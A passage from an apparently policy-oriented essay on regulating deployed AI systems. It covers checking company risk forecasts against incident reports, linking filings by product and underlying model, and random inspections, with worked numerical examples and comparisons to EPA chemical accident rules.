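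Rao and colleagues also compared totals rather than individual models, so they could not tell whether a developer had foreseen the failure of its own model. Allmendinger and colleagues could check this for companies that file with the US securities regulator. A regulator that knew which system each filing covered and had later incident reports could check it for every filing.

### Testing predictions against results

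A form can ask for predictions precise enough to check. Suppose it asks each company for the chance that its system will have a serious failure within a year, and 1,000 companies answer "below 1%". A year later, 40 of them report a serious failure. If they had all been right, the regulator could have expected at most ten:

1,000 × 1% = 10

As a group, the companies underestimated the risk by at least a factor of four. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference if the failures were independent. But the regulator can't conclude that any particular one of the 40 companies made a bad prediction, because up to ten failures would have been normal even if all 1,000 had judged correctly.

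The regulator can learn more by comparing companies that gave different answers.

| Stated chance of a serious failure | Companies | Most failures to expect | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 40 (4%) |
| 1% to 5% | 300 | 15 | 18 (6%) |
| 5% to 20% | 100 | 20 | 12 (12%) |

In this example the most confident companies were badly wrong, but companies that expected more failures had more. The regulator could use the answers to decide whom to inspect first, even though it should not believe the numbers. If all three groups had failed at the same rate, the answers would not have helped with that decision either.

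The regulator could also group the predictions by author. If one consultancy had written 200 of the "below 1%" assessments and 20 of its clients had failures, its clients' failure rate would be 10%, compared with 2.5% for the other 800 companies. The consultancy might have riskier clients, but the regulator would have a good reason to read its other assessments.

Underreporting and shared causes can distort the result. If companies report only half of their failures, the 40 reports represent 80 failures, and the group was wrong by a factor of eight. If one faulty update caused most of the failures, the companies made one shared mistake rather than 40 separate ones. The regulator should then question the vendor before concluding that hundreds of employers were careless.

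The test also requires risk assessments and incident reports to use the same definitions. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between categories for future risks and records of actual incidents as an open problem. If a company predicts "unfair treatment" and later reports a "ranking error", nobody can tell whether it foresaw the problem. The regulator should use one list of failures for both forms, and state how bad a failure must be to count as serious.

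Companies will adapt to how the regulator uses their answers. If it inspects companies that predict trouble, many will say "below 1%". If it fines those whose predictions turn out wrong, they will choose "5% to 20%" to be safe. The regulator would do better to use the predictions mainly to judge groups and methods, and to base penalties on what a company did about the risks it knew of. Even then, the test needs hundreds of filers, so it would not work for the few frontier developers that send summaries to California under SB 53.

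### Linking filings about the same system

Chemical plants use shared names for the chemicals they hold, so researchers could see that ammonia was involved in 658 of the accidents reported in the first round and chlorine in 516. AI products have no such shared names. Two employers may use different names for the same hiring software, and both may be unaware that it runs on a language model from another company.

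Suppose 250 of the 1,000 confident companies bought their software from ten small vendors, with 25 customers each. In each group of 25, three companies report a serious failure. With an overall failure rate of 4%, the regulator would expect one. Three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so no single vendor stands out. But if all ten vendors built their products on the same underlying model, the regulator can combine their customers:

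With the shared model: 30 ÷ 250 = 12%

Without it: 10 ÷ 750 ≈ 1.3%

The difference is now far too large to be due to chance. To find it, the regulator needs an identification number for each product and a record of the model it runs on. The regulator could issue the number when a vendor registers, and the vendor would give it to its customers. The vendor would also record the underlying model and the date of each change, because an employer usually can't know either.

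The regulator shouldn't blame the model until it knows how many people each group of companies assessed. If the 250 companies assessed nine million people and the other 750 assessed three million, both groups had about 3.3 failures per million people. The shared model would then be no worse than the alternatives, just used on more people. The chemical plans similarly don't record when a plant started or stopped each process, so Kleindorfer and colleagues could not calculate accident rates for particular processes. An AI form should ask for the number of people assessed and the dates of use.

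Some vendors would object that their choice of model is a trade secret. This information may be valuable to a competitor, but the regulator can keep it confidential and still use it to group the filings. A more practical difficulty is that vendors may switch models often or send different requests to different models. They could file the dates of major changes and keep detailed logs in case of an investigation.

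Companies would also bear the cost. Kleindorfer and colleagues roughly estimated that the whole chemical rule cost $23.4 million a year in 2007 dollars, or about $1,900 per facility. That covers more than paperwork, so a few extra fields on an AI form should cost much less. The cost would fall hardest on small vendors, which is another reason to let them describe each product only once.

### Inspecting a random sample

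Even linked filings contain only what companies report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and others independently check their safety claims and risk assessments. The report deals with the most powerful models, but the argument applies at least as well to thousands of employers whose filings nobody has time to question.

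Suppose a regulator chooses 300 of 10,000 filers at random and examines their records. It finds serious failures at 15 of them, but only three of the 15 had reported one. The regulator can estimate that about 5% of all filers had a serious failure, with a plausible range of 3% to 8%. It can also estimate that about one in five of those filers reported one, but this estimate is much rougher, with a range of 7% to 45%, because it rests on only 15 cases.

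These estimates would change how the regulator reads the rest of its files. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 confident companies reported a failure. If companies report only one failure in five, the true number was closer to 200. Inspectors would also learn whether careful companies report a larger share of their failures than careless ones, and could correct for that when comparing products.

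Inspectors have to choose companies at random to estimate how common failures are. If they visit only companies with complaints or alarming filings, they will find many failures but can't estimate how many the other companies have. Random inspections can also find failures that nobody has complained about, provided inspectors test the software as well as read the records.

At a week each, 300 random inspections would take about six staff years, and most would find nothing. A smaller agency could inspect 100 companies a year and combine three years of results, though software may change a lot in that time. It could also sample heavily used systems more often and adjust the results for this. Companies with clean records may resent the visits, but a low chance of inspection for everyone is easier to defend than repeated visits to companies that reported their failures honestly.

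Inspectors would see more trade secrets than companies have to disclose on any form. The chemical plans provide a precedent for handling sensitive information. The EPA's 1999 online database left out the worst-case scenarios, and the agency took the rest offline for security reasons after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For the study of worst-case releases, EPA staff either did the analysis themselves or hid the identity of the plants. The researchers could still publish their results, but people who lived near a plant had to visit a federal reading room to look up its worst-case scenario.
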